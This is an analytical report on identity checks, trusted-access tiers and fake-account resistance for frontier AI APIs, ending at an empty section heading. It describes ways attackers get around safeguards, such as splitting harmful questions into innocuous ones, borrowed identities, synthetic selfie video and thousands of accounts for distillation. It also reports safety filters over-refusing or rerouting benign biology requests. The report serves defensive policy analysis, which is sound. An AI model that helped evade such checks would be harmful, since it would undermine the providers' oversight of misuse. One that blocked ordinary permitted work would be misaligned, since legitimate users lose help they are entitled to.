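# Identity checks, trusted-access tiers and resistance to fake accounts for frontier AI APIs

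## What an identity check can and cannot establish

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable AI models but keep the weights, the numbers from training that make a model work, on their own computers or a cloud company's. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. A model available only this way is called a closed model, and the interface through which a customer's software sends requests is an API (application programming interface).

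Every request to a closed model runs on machines that the seller or its partner controls, so the seller can turn people away. AI companies increasingly ask some customers for a passport or a company registration number, bar some countries and owners altogether, and offer certain risky abilities only to vetted users, an arrangement called a trusted-access tier. Banks call the underlying practice "know your customer" (KYC), which means establishing who a customer is before and while serving them. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), one commentator likened OpenAI's check to the KYC rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow against money laundering.

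A seller can have a customer's legal name, address and photograph on file without knowing what the customer wants the model for or whether the same person runs many other accounts.

### How a customer gets access

With Anthropic's Claude models, for example, a customer opens an account in Anthropic's console and creates an organization. The organization contains workspaces, where the customer adds members and issues API keys, as Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits* explains. An API key is a secret string that software attaches to each request so that the seller can tell which organization to charge. The organization pays for its requests with credit bought in advance.

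Anthropic's developer documentation page *Rate limits* gives a monthly spending cap of $500 for organizations on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. Separate limits govern how many requests an organization can send each minute and how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) it can use. A new organization may begin on a still lower tier, and its limits rise automatically as it builds up a history. Anthropic describes the low starting limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. The seller can place some trust in an account that has existed for a while and has paid its bills, without knowing anyone's name. But the limits apply to each organization separately, so someone with ten organizations has ten sets of limits.

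Many customers never deal with the model's maker directly, because cloud companies sell access too. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers Claude in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the models, sets the limits and processes the data. It does not share that data with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Claude Platform*. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the models and processes the prompts and outputs, while AWS processes the billing and identity data. So the model's maker may not see what customers ask, and where it does, another company may handle the records of who they are.

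AWS's *Request access to models* lists a valid payment method as an entry requirement. For most routes to Anthropic's models on Bedrock, first-time customers must also submit a form that describes their intended use and gives a website. Students can give a GitHub profile instead of a website. On ordinary commercial accounts, access begins as soon as the customer submits the form, so there is little time to check it first.

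One API customer may also have thousands of users, since many customers build the model into their own products. An analyst told IT Brew that OpenAI's check verifies the organization and not its individual users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, which is a scrambled but stable label for the end user. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes a similar system for platforms that serve or resell Claude. The platform supplies each end customer's details, which Anthropic does not verify, although the platform can also send the end customer to a verification portal.

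### Five questions

It is easy to talk as if one passport scan settled everything a seller might want to know about a customer. There are at least five separate things to find out:

- Identity: who is this?
- Continuity: is this the same party as before?
- Uniqueness: does this party hold other accounts?
- Legitimacy: does it have a recognised reason to use a risky ability?
- Conduct: what will it do?

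The methods for checking **identity** are the most developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines that break an identity check into three steps, described in its *Identity Proofing Overview*. The checker first collects enough documents and details to single out one real person (resolution), then confirms that the documents are authentic and the details accurate (validation). Last, the checker confirms that the person presenting the documents is the person they were issued to, for instance by comparing a face with the photograph (verification). If all three steps succeed, the checker can say, to a stated level of confidence, that the claimed person exists and is the one presenting the documents. NIST expressly leaves it to others to decide whether that person is suitable for, or entitled to, the service, so someone who intends to poison people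 can pass the check under their real name.

Knowing a customer's name is still useful. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes ordinary identity checks for moderately risky material, mainly because they leave a trail for investigators and deter some people. Both benefits depend on the customer fearing the consequences.

**Continuity** means that someone is a subscriber the service has authenticated before. Services establish it with passwords and keys, which NIST covers in a separate volume, *Authentication and Authenticator Management*. A service can do this for years without learning a name. NIST notes that an account can have a distinct meaning within a service while the real person behind it stays unknown. An API key is rather weak evidence of continuity, because it shows only that the sender has the key, which could be borrowed or stolen. Sellers also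 want to know whether a new customer is someone they have already banned. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns customers that when OpenAI blocks an end user by safety identifier, the block will work only if the customer can stop that user from opening a new account.

An identity check does not by itself establish **uniqueness**, though people often assume it does. One person can have several genuine digital identities. To find duplicates, the seller has to compare each new document or face with those already on file and then refuse the repeats. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an individual can verify only one account or organization, and trying to verify several may lead to blocked access.

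A consultant who has used her passport to verify her own firm may later try to verify a client's organization with it. She passes on identity because the passport is real and her face matches the photo. Although she has done nothing wrong, she fails on uniqueness because she has already used the passport for another organization.

The opposite error, counting one party as several, is more serious. If a man persuades three friends to verify accounts and then runs all three himself, the accounts pass a uniqueness check because each friend is real and has only one account. The seller wanted to count the parties in control of the accounts, which the check does not measure.

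In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many identities that a system takes for separate parties. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are possible except under unrealistic conditions. Where an authority does exist, resistance to these attacks depends heavily on the identity cost, which is what an attacker must pay for each additional account that passes the checks.

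**Legitimacy** concerns the purpose of a request, which the request itself may not reveal. Wybitul gives the example of someone asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask that, and so might someone trying to help a virus escape the immune system. Knowledge that is useful for both legitimate work and serious harm is called dual-use. Customers can explain their purpose in the chat, but a liar's explanation will read much like an honest person's. A legitimacy check therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as an employer or a safety certificate. The Bedrock form collects a reason, but collecting a reason does not verify it. OpenAI separates identity from permission, so a customer who has completed verification may still need a separate review before using certain models or features.

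An identity check cannot establish how a customer will behave. Credentials help predict this, but a licensed virologist can still misuse a model or leave a laptop open for someone else to use, so the provider also has to monitor what customers do. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, warns an organization that repeatedly crosses a high threshold, and cuts off its access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. Verified users can still lose access. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* includes an entry for users whose accounts were banned after verification, and one version of the page lists repeated policy violations and sign-up from an unsupported location among the reasons.

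### Three adversaries

How useful these checks are depends on whom the seller hopes to stop. Three kinds of adversary recur in this field, and they need quite different things.

The single-account attacker is a person with one harmful task, such as getting help with a pathogen or with breaking into a hospital's network. Legitimacy and conduct matter most here. The attacker may have a genuine passport and no criminal record. A limit of one account per person does nothing, because this attacker needs only one, and spending caps barely hinder someone who needs only a few good answers. Verifying identity can deter an attacker who fears a police visit. Monitoring conduct is the natural way to catch them, but conduct can be hard to interpret. Wybitul describes attackers who break an openly harmful question into a series of mundane ones, each of which a safety system would let through. Continuity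 and uniqueness matter only once the attacker has been banned and needs another account, and by then they may already have the help they wanted.

The barred company wants steady service from a seller that refuses to deal with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) stated that the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Such a company may want the model for ordinary work. Its programmers ask for the same help as everybody else's, so their usage doesn't reveal who they work for, and their reasons would satisfy most reviewers. Identity is therefore decisive for this adversary, but it is hard to establish because the seller has to learn who is behind the account as well as whose name is on it.

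The usual documents may not show who owns a business. Anthropic asks a business for its legal name, address and registration number, along with photo ID from the person who submits them, but its published list does not include ownership. A diligent checker might trace the owners through the registration number, but a foreign subsidiary could supply every item truthfully without naming its parent company.

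A one-account limit is a small obstacle to such a company, which can do a great deal with a single organization on a high usage tier. Losing the account is a bigger problem if the company has built its products on it, and a ban keeps harming the company for as long as the seller can recognise it when it returns under another name.

The bulk collector needs a very large number of outputs, typically for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but distillation becomes a problem when a competitor does it without permission. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.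 These counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies.

The accounts averaged just under 700 exchanges each, which is not much for a piece of software. The limit on requests per minute would not have forced the collectors to use so many accounts. Anthropic now allows a Start-tier organization 4,000 requests a minute on several of its models. At that rate, one account could in principle send 16 million requests in under three days, if spending caps and token limits did not stop it first. Using many accounts gets a collector past the spending caps and makes the campaign harder to detect. Anthropic wrote that a typical prompt from these campaigns may look harmless on its own, and that the pattern emerges only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

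A seller facing a bulk collector most needs to know whether each account belongs to a different person and how the accounts behave as a group. If a limit of one account per person held perfectly, 24,000 accounts would require 24,000 willing people. Without such a limit, the seller has to work out afterwards which accounts belong together. Anthropic did this in DeepSeek's case partly from shared payment methods and synchronized traffic. Closing accounts one by one achieved little because new ones replaced them.

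An organization can be more than one of these adversaries at once. The three Chinese companies Anthropic described were both barred companies and bulk collectors, and a control that stops them in one role may not stop them in the other. If MiniMax had been limited to a single account with an ordinary spending cap, it could hardly have gathered 13 million exchanges, but a few of its engineers could still have used Claude at work every day.

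## How AI companies verify people and organizations

OpenAI began asking some API customers for government ID in April 2025. The process, called Verified Organization, gave them access to the company's more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), where IDV means identity verification. Anthropic began checking the identities of some Claude users a year later. It hired Persona, a San Francisco company that checks identities for other businesses. OpenAI's customers also deal with Persona.

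The customer photographs an ID, may have to take a selfie, and supplies registration details if the account belongs to a business. Persona reports the result to the AI company, which decides what to do with it.

### What triggers a check

Opening an ordinary Claude API account doesn't normally trigger an identity check. According to Anthropic's *I created a Claude Console organization*, a new customer only has to pay and describe the organization and its intended use.

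Anthropic tells users that they may have to verify their identity to use certain unnamed capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Its spokespeople have given more specific but not entirely consistent explanations. In April 2026, one said the checks applied to a small number of cases where the company saw signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In June, the company described them as a way to appeal for a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*.

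OpenAI usually verifies customers before giving them access. A customer may have to verify a business, a person or both before using certain models, features or programs, while advertisers need to verify only the business. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also occasionally asks users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services at all, and it makes no exceptions.

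What triggers an ID check matters a good deal when an attacker has many accounts. If the seller asks for ID only after an account looks suspicious, an honest user can clear their name, but an attacker can abandon that account and carry on with the rest. If the seller instead requires ID for access to a particular model, the check applies to every new account that seeks access, so honest users have to show ID as well.

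### The document

Anthropic accepts original, physical photo IDs from most governments, such as passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards. The document must be legible, undamaged and unexpired. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots, scans, photos of photos, student cards, employee badges, temporary paper IDs or mobile driver's licenses. OpenAI's rules are much the same, though it also lists residence permits and employment authorization cards as acceptable.

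Requiring a physical card makes sense when the vendor checks a photograph of the ID, because software can examine a real card's print and surface, whereas a screenshot may have been edited. The ban on digital IDs also excludes those that carry a cryptographic signature from the issuing government, which is harder to fake than a plastic card. But a photograph of a phone screen doesn't capture that signature, so the vendor would need to receive the digital ID directly to check it.

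When an identity document passes, the vendor has found no sign of forgery or alteration, and the details are consistent with each other. This result is more reliable if the vendor can also check the details against the issuing government's records. Otherwise, the vendor relies on the document's appearance, and a good enough forgery will pass. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an error rate for these checks on its help pages.

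The person submitting a genuine document may not be its owner. Someone who finds a passport on a train, for example, can photograph it as easily as the owner can.

### The selfie

The live selfie is meant to catch someone using another person's ID. Software converts the face into a facial geometry template, a numerical description of its shape, and compares it with the portrait on the ID, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. A liveness test also looks for evidence that a living person, rather than a photograph or recording, is in front of the camera.

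Anthropic says users "may be asked" for a selfie, so some people may pass with only an identity document. In the spring it let them use a phone or a computer's webcam, but by November 2026 it was asking for a phone. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. A plausible one is that a vendor can trust a phone's camera more than whatever camera is attached to a computer.

Face matching produces a similarity score, and someone has to set the threshold for a match. A stricter threshold rejects more impostors, but also more legitimate users who have aged or grown a beard since the photo was taken. Attackers can defeat this step with altered or wholly synthetic video that resembles the portrait and passes for a live person, so that the vendor accepts a valid document from the wrong person.

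If the document check misses a forged ID that carries the attacker's own photograph beside an invented name, the selfie check will miss it too, because the faces will match.

### Real people who lend their identity

Better software could detect both kinds of deception above, but not a lent identity, like those of the three friends who verified accounts for one man. The passport and the selfie are both real, so better cameras or forgery detection won't help the seller find out who uses the account afterwards.

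The seller can, however, limit how many accounts each lender can open. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that when verification launched, OpenAI let one ID verify one organization every 90 days. One cooperative passport holder could therefore verify about four organizations a year. The current rule allows each individual one account or organization and doesn't mention a new allowance after 90 days. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that OpenAI wanted to tie each developer to a single client organization, which would make the organizations easier to vet.

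The tighter rule makes each lender less useful to an attacker. Whether it stops any attackers depends on how much lenders charge, much as the strength of a phone-number check depends on how much another number costs.

### The business behind the account

When Anthropic launched its checks, its instructions covered only individuals. It has since added business verification, which combines a company's registration details with the photo ID of whoever submits them.

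A business applying to OpenAI for verification must give its name exactly as it appears in official records, along with accurate information about its activities or its intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also request official documents and evidence that the applicant has authority to act for the business. It may compare the answers with registration or tax records and screen the business for compliance or other risks. It then approves the application, declines it or asks for more information.

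A match in a company register shows that the company exists on paper. In many countries anyone can read the register, so knowing a firm's name and number is poor evidence of working there. It therefore matters whether the applicant is authorized to act for the firm, but Anthropic's published list of requirements doesn't include that question. Anthropic may still ask it in some cases, but an applicant who supplied only the required details could have copied the company's information from a public website.

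Confirming that a person has authority to represent a company is not enough, because the company may have been registered last week purely to obtain an account. Its director could still truthfully say that she represents it.

### The result, and who keeps the pictures

Passing Persona's check does not guarantee access. OpenAI's listed reasons for denial include blurry photos, mismatched faces and an organization's failure to meet OpenAI's eligibility requirements. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, one customer complained that Persona had verified his documents in August 2025 but OpenAI had still refused him. This is only his account, but it fits OpenAI's description of the process.

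In October 2026, several holders of Russian passports said that Anthropic suspended their Claude accounts after they completed the identity check. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that there was no independent evidence that nationality alone was responsible, and that Anthropic had not publicly addressed the complaints. Still, a successful check gives the seller new facts about a customer that it can act on.

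Persona collects and holds the images of the ID and the selfie. Anthropic says it does not copy them to its own systems, though its staff can open the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic is the "data controller", the legal term for the party that decides how and why to use personal data. It therefore sets the rules for what Persona may do with the images and how long Persona keeps them, but its help page gives no retention period. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the images.

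Anthropic has also made that page vaguer about who holds a user's passport photo. It used to name Persona as the only other company involved and state that Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic set. The November 2026 version refers to "fraud prevention partners" and omits the sentence about deletion. The changes may only be tidying, or they may reflect new vendors.

### What changed in June 2026

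Anthropic began running ID checks in April 2026, but news coverage treated its new privacy policy, published on June 8 and effective July 8, as their start. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares the April and June versions of the help page side by side. The accepted documents and the promises about data are the same in both versions, and only the instructions for appeals differ.

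Anthropic's policy added a formal category called "Verification Data", which covers both age and identity checks. According to a before-and-after comparison by ConductAtlas, the category includes an image of the ID and the information on it, a photo or video of the user, facial geometry templates, and the verification result. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that some jurisdictions may treat the templates as biometric data.

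According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change applies only to the consumer plans, Claude Free, Pro and Max. Customers of the developer platform, which businesses use to access the API, have separate commercial terms, so the disputed policy does not cover most of the customers that API controls are meant to sort.

Anthropic also rewrote its clause on disclosure. The old policy let it give personal data to regulators when the law required it or to assist investigations, and to third parties for reasons such as preventing fraud or protecting someone's safety. The new clause names law enforcement and allows disclosure where Anthropic believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its terms. The old policy already allowed much of this. But on the help page, Anthropic promises to share verification data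 beyond its partners only when valid legal process requires it, a commitment that is narrower than the policy's general clause on personal data and in tension with it.

### Failed checks and appeals

Anthropic gives users several attempts at the identity check. Users who run out of attempts can contact the company through a form. Someone who passes and is then banned can appeal to the Safeguards team, which enforces Anthropic's usage rules.

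Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals, equal to about 3.5% of bans, and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. These figures cover every kind of ban. They can't be used to calculate how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake, because a person running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, and an honest user may sign up with a competitor instead of appealing.

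OpenAI offers less recourse after a failed check. Its staff cannot manually override a result, and the company won't give further details about a decision. Customers can retry or appeal only if the particular verification process allows it. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a customer blamed a failed check on a language mismatch in the software that reads text from the document. The customer was told that the system did not support retries and that support staff could not reset it.

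The security argument for allowing only one attempt is that a forger with unlimited attempts could adjust a document until it passed. But someone who photographed a genuine card in bad light also gets no second try.

### The dispute over Persona

A face is harder to change than a password after a leak, and the law in some places reflects this. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a class action under the act, as The Next Web noted in its coverage of Anthropic's policy.

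Much of the anger, though, has been about Persona. One of its investors is Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, who also co-founded the surveillance and data company Palantir. Founders Fund has also invested in Anthropic. The objections surfaced before Claude's checks began, when the chat platform Discord ran a limited test of Persona for checking users' ages in the UK in January 2026. Discord then dropped Persona. It said it now required any company that estimates age from a face to do so entirely on the user's device, and that Persona did not meet that standard.

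On February 16, during the dispute, a security researcher using the name vmfunc published an account of Persona code found on a server authorized for US government use. According to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2,456 files were accessible. The files described software that could run 269 distinct checks and compare faces against watchlists. vmfunc's follow-up, *the watchers, pt. 2*, also listed a function for filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office.

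Persona disputed the significance of all this. Its chief executive, Rick Song, told Fortune (2026) that the files were an uncompressed version of the front-end code that already runs on every visitor's device. Persona (2026) said the code contained no customer data or credentials, and that it shut the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the post. Its chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said Thiel has no board seat or operational role, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. She also denied that Persona was a partner of any federal agency, according to MediaPost's *Discord Ditches Age-Verification Partner Following User Backlash* (2026).

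Persona's denial of a leak seems to hold up. None of these accounts reports finding a customer's passport among the files, and a list of the software's functions doesn't show which ones Anthropic or OpenAI has switched on. Persona's denial about federal agencies is weaker than it sounds. The company may have had no federal customers in February 2026, but it was preparing to serve them. It said it had built the exposed site while seeking FedRAMP authorization, the approval a cloud service needs before federal agencies can use it widely.

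An earlier breach at Discord, which did not involve Persona, is a stronger reason for worry. In October 2025, data from Discord's age checks leaked through a customer service contractor that handled appeals, according to Biometric Update's *Discord apologizes for Persona snafu, delays global age verification rollout*. Appeals are a weak point because they require people to look at the documents. Anthropic's reviewers open records on Persona's platform without making another copy, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

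Sharing a verification company also concentrates risk. Persona's clients have included Roblox and Reddit as well as the two AI companies, so a serious breach there could expose people who thought they had trusted separate businesses. But if every AI company built its own store of passport photos, there would be more places to break into, and some would probably have worse security than a specialist.

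Discord keeps face scans on the user's phone, which works best when a company needs to know only whether someone is old enough. This method is poorly suited to enforcing a rule like OpenAI's limit of one organization per person, because OpenAI or its vendor must keep some data from the first check to recognise the same passport or face again. Deleting that data promptly protects the user but also erases the evidence of repeat use. Researchers have proposed anonymous credentials as a way around this problem, but the checks on Claude and OpenAI's API rely on ordinary identity documents.

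The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has a more fundamental objection: people shouldn't have to hand over sensitive personal information just to use basic online services (EFF, 2026). EFF was writing about age verification, but the argument also applies to chatbots. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* is more favorable to ID checks, predicting that they will deter some attackers and make activity easier to trace. But Forrester also considers them unwarranted for simple queries, and warns that users may switch to vendors that don't ask for ID or may run models on their own machines. Anthropic's defence against these objections therefore depends partly on continuing to ask only "a small subset" of users for ID.

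### People without the right papers

Some people are willing to verify their identity but cannot because they lack an accepted document. Someone waiting for a replacement license may have only the temporary paper version, which both companies refuse. Others have let their passport expire because they don't travel, or have a digital ID but no physical card.

OpenAI also requires the ID to come from a country or territory on its supported list, which raises a problem for migrants. In a forum thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, a customer asked the company whether a Russian passport rules a person out wherever they live. Under OpenAI's current wording, the answer depends on which country issued the ID, not on where the holder lives. A residence permit from a supported country might help, since OpenAI accepts permits, but OpenAI also says that the ID must come from "your country's government",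 and it's unclear which country that is for an immigrant.

The consequences of failing verification are fairly mild for now. OpenAI lets unverified customers keep the access they already have, and according to the forum reply about retries, some advanced models might later become available without verification. A developer who fails can keep an existing product running but may lack access to newer models that competitors can use.

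## Why access to risky biology abilities is tied to who is asking

In June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, automatically redirected certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic has since opened its Mythos models to vetted life scientists as well. As a result, a vetted scientist and an unvetted user can ask the same question about a virus and get answers of different quality.

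### The argument from dual use

Wybitul argues that those two people should be treated differently. He divides questions into those that are harmless whoever asks, those that are dangerous whoever asks, and a grey zone where the harm depends on who is asking and why. His question about antibodies and viral surface proteins is in the grey zone, so a safety system that has only the wording to go on must either refuse a vaccine researcher or help an attacker.

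Specialists seem able to agree on which biology questions a model should answer only for verified researchers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes how 15 specialists wrote 542 prompts for the BioTIER benchmark and approved each one by consensus over three rounds. They judged that a model should refuse 249 of the prompts for everyone, answer 144 for everyone, and discuss the research in the other 149 with verified researchers but not with the general public. The specialists chose the prompts themselves, so these numbers don't show how often such questions come up in practice.

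Wybitul's next premise is that nothing the user types can establish which kind of user is asking. He goes through the usual safety methods to show that each one lacks the necessary information. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Safety training teaches a model to judge whether a request looks legitimate, but only from the conversation, which the user wrote. Separate filter programs rely on the same conversation. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the text doesn't contain the missing fact of whether the user works in a laboratory. For the same reason, Wybitul treats resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to break its rules, as a separate problem.

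A long history of ordinary laboratory questions would be some evidence that a user does honest work, but a patient attacker can ask the same questions.

The last premise is that verified facts about users can distinguish legitimate users from attackers when the text of their requests can't. An identity document, a post at a research institute or a government certificate comes from outside the conversation and is harder to fake than a sentence. None of these shows what someone intends, so the argument depends on the weaker claim that people who hold such credentials are much less likely to be attackers than people who don't, or are easier to catch afterwards. That claim is plausible, but Wybitul doesn't measure it.

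Wybitul's conclusion is easier to justify if the model already refuses a question. Offering verified users an answer then makes no honest person worse off, since anyone who dislikes the check can decline it and be refused as before. If the model now answers the question freely, a new check burdens every honest user who asks. Wybitul accepts that burden only in fields dangerous enough to justify it, and he thinks pathogen biology is one. He cites research finding that leading models had more practical knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists.

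### Matching a credential to each kind of question

In Wybitul's scheme, experts first sort sensitive knowledge into categories by field and degree of risk. Biologists already grade work with dangerous organisms by biosafety level, but those grades apply to whole organisms, so the experts would have to divide work on a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining, growing and purifying it, and judge how often each part is used for harmless purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because it lists precursor chemicals as well as finished agents. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may not divide this way if every part is also essential to ordinary research.

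The model provider then attaches a credential to each category. In his illustration, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. The last rule is severe because it would block an immunology student without a certification who asks about antibodies and surface proteins while revising for an exam.

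When a model's output falls into a restricted category, the system checks whether the user holds the required credential. If the user doesn't and the classification is high-confidence, the system refuses and names the missing credential. If confidence is lower, the system might answer, with closer logging and an extra safety review before the user sees the output. Repeat offenders could face tighter limits.

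Wybitul says an ordinary identity check costs under $2 per user, although the price he cites, from the payments company Stripe, starts at $2. Both figures cover only the check for moderately risky material. He gives no price for examining a biosafety certificate from an unfamiliar country, which would take a person some time.

Wybitul also estimates that even a crude version of the scheme, which required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. By comparison, he says an existing set of safety filters wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The 0.85% comes from a million anonymized conversations on Claude's Free and Pro plans, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose labels contained fragments such as "virus", "genom" or "infect". His list also included "neuro" and "cell", so he probably counted a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens.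 On the other hand, the data left out API customers, who probably include biotechnology firms.

The burden can also be small on average but large for a few people. Most Claude users would never notice the check, while a virologist might encounter it in nearly every conversation. A one-time check would make this tolerable, provided she can pass it.

Wybitul calls the scheme a high-level proposal. He did not build a classifier or try the credentials on anyone, so he has no figure for how many attackers they would stop.

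### How much better filters can do on their own

A provider also needs a reliable way to detect when an answer falls into a restricted category. Wybitul considers training separate models with and without the risky knowledge, which would be robust but might mean maintaining dozens of versions. He also describes a model that keeps each risky subject in its own removable module, but this is still theoretical. The practical option is a filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Filters have to be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference.

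Anthropic chose filters for Fable that send flagged questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the company was rerouting questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic updated the filter in August 2026, and biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by roughly 85%, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. If the newer filter is accurate, about six in seven of the biology requests rerouted earlier did not need to be.

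That improvement did not require checking anyone's identity or credentials. In this case, much of the friction that Wybitul hoped to relieve with credentials came from an imprecise filter. But after the update, Fable 5.1 still passed requests that Anthropic considered dual-use to another model, Claude Opus 5, including requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Even a filter that accurately separates virology from botany can't distinguish between individual virologists.

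SecureBio's tests of 52 models support this. The most cautious model refused almost all of the prompts that the specialists wanted kept from the public, and the least cautious refused under 10%. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and even the worst answered 75%. When cautious models refused too much, it was mostly on questions closely related to the dangerous ones. In the three months SecureBio spent finishing the work, Google increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the risky prompts by almost 30%, with no loss on the harmless ones. The score counts a refusal of any of the 149 grey-zone prompts as correct because it assumes that a member of the public is asking, so it doesn't measure how well a provider serves verified researchers who should get an answer.

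In the same tests, no open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) refused even half of the risky prompts. SecureBio estimates that the most capable closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones. Credential checks only work when people have to use a model through its host, so a closed provider's checks may delay attackers by months rather than stop them permanently.

### Four levels of risk for specialist tools

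The concern extends beyond general chatbots to specialist AI tools, trained on biological data, that biologists use to predict how proteins fold or to design new ones. Many of these tools come from university groups that publish everything, so the first decision is whether to release the model at all. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a scheme for making that decision. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) combines the danger of the tool with the kind of access on offer.

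| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may use it through an API | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, without experimental validation | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
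| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | The same, with a specific project that needs it |

A tool moves up the scale if someone could use it for a recognized kind of misuse, such as making a pathogen more harmful. Its level may also rise if the developers trained it on new experimental data, if it produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it applies to many organisms. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full risk assessment by people who understand how weapons programs work, but recognize that many developers lack access to such people.

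Offering a tool only through an API lowers the requirement by one step, because the developer keeps the model and can monitor how many queries each user sends, screen requests for dangerous pathogens and cut off a user's access. Someone who has the full model can remove its safeguards, train it further and share it, and the developer cannot get it back.

Suppose a researcher at a small university wants to use the level 3 tool in the table to help a gene therapy get past patients' immune systems. She first asks for API access. The developer runs an automated check of her email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a relevant institution. A university email address is good evidence of one. If the developer has never heard of the university, it looks for a website. It doesn't ask for her passport or research plan.

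A few months later she asks for the weights to adapt the tool to her own laboratory's data. The developer now asks for stronger proof of her identity, which could be a video call or a government ID. It also checks that she belongs to the scientific community, for instance through her publications or her record on ORCID, a registry of researchers. She has to give a reason for wanting the tool. Adapting it to new data should qualify, since Carter and Butchello want developers to accept reproducing and building on earlier work as legitimate reasons where possible. If a training course on protecting such tools exists, she takes it. Only a level 4 tool would require her to document a particular project, perhaps with a grant letter or a call to a colleague.

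She then signs a license that forbids her to share the model. If a colleague asks for a copy, only the license prevents her from giving one. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could instead let researchers work with the weights on a protected computer that blocks downloads. Some APIs also let users adapt a model without seeing its weights, which might have worked just as well for her.

The checks for API access at level 3 are fairly light. An intruder who takes over a university email account could pass them, and none of the listed checks tests for a second account belonging to the same person. Carter and Butchello suggest extra verification for people who send unusually many queries, but someone with several accounts could keep each one below the threshold.

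Carter and Butchello took much of their method from companies that make DNA to order, which already screen their customers. For risky orders, those companies often go beyond level 4 by asking for a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello require no checks for level 1 tools, because software does not supply the materials needed to make what it designs. Their scheme draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop. These sources are good evidence of what developers would find workable, but no one has yet tested the checks against an impostor.

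### Letting institutions vouch for researchers

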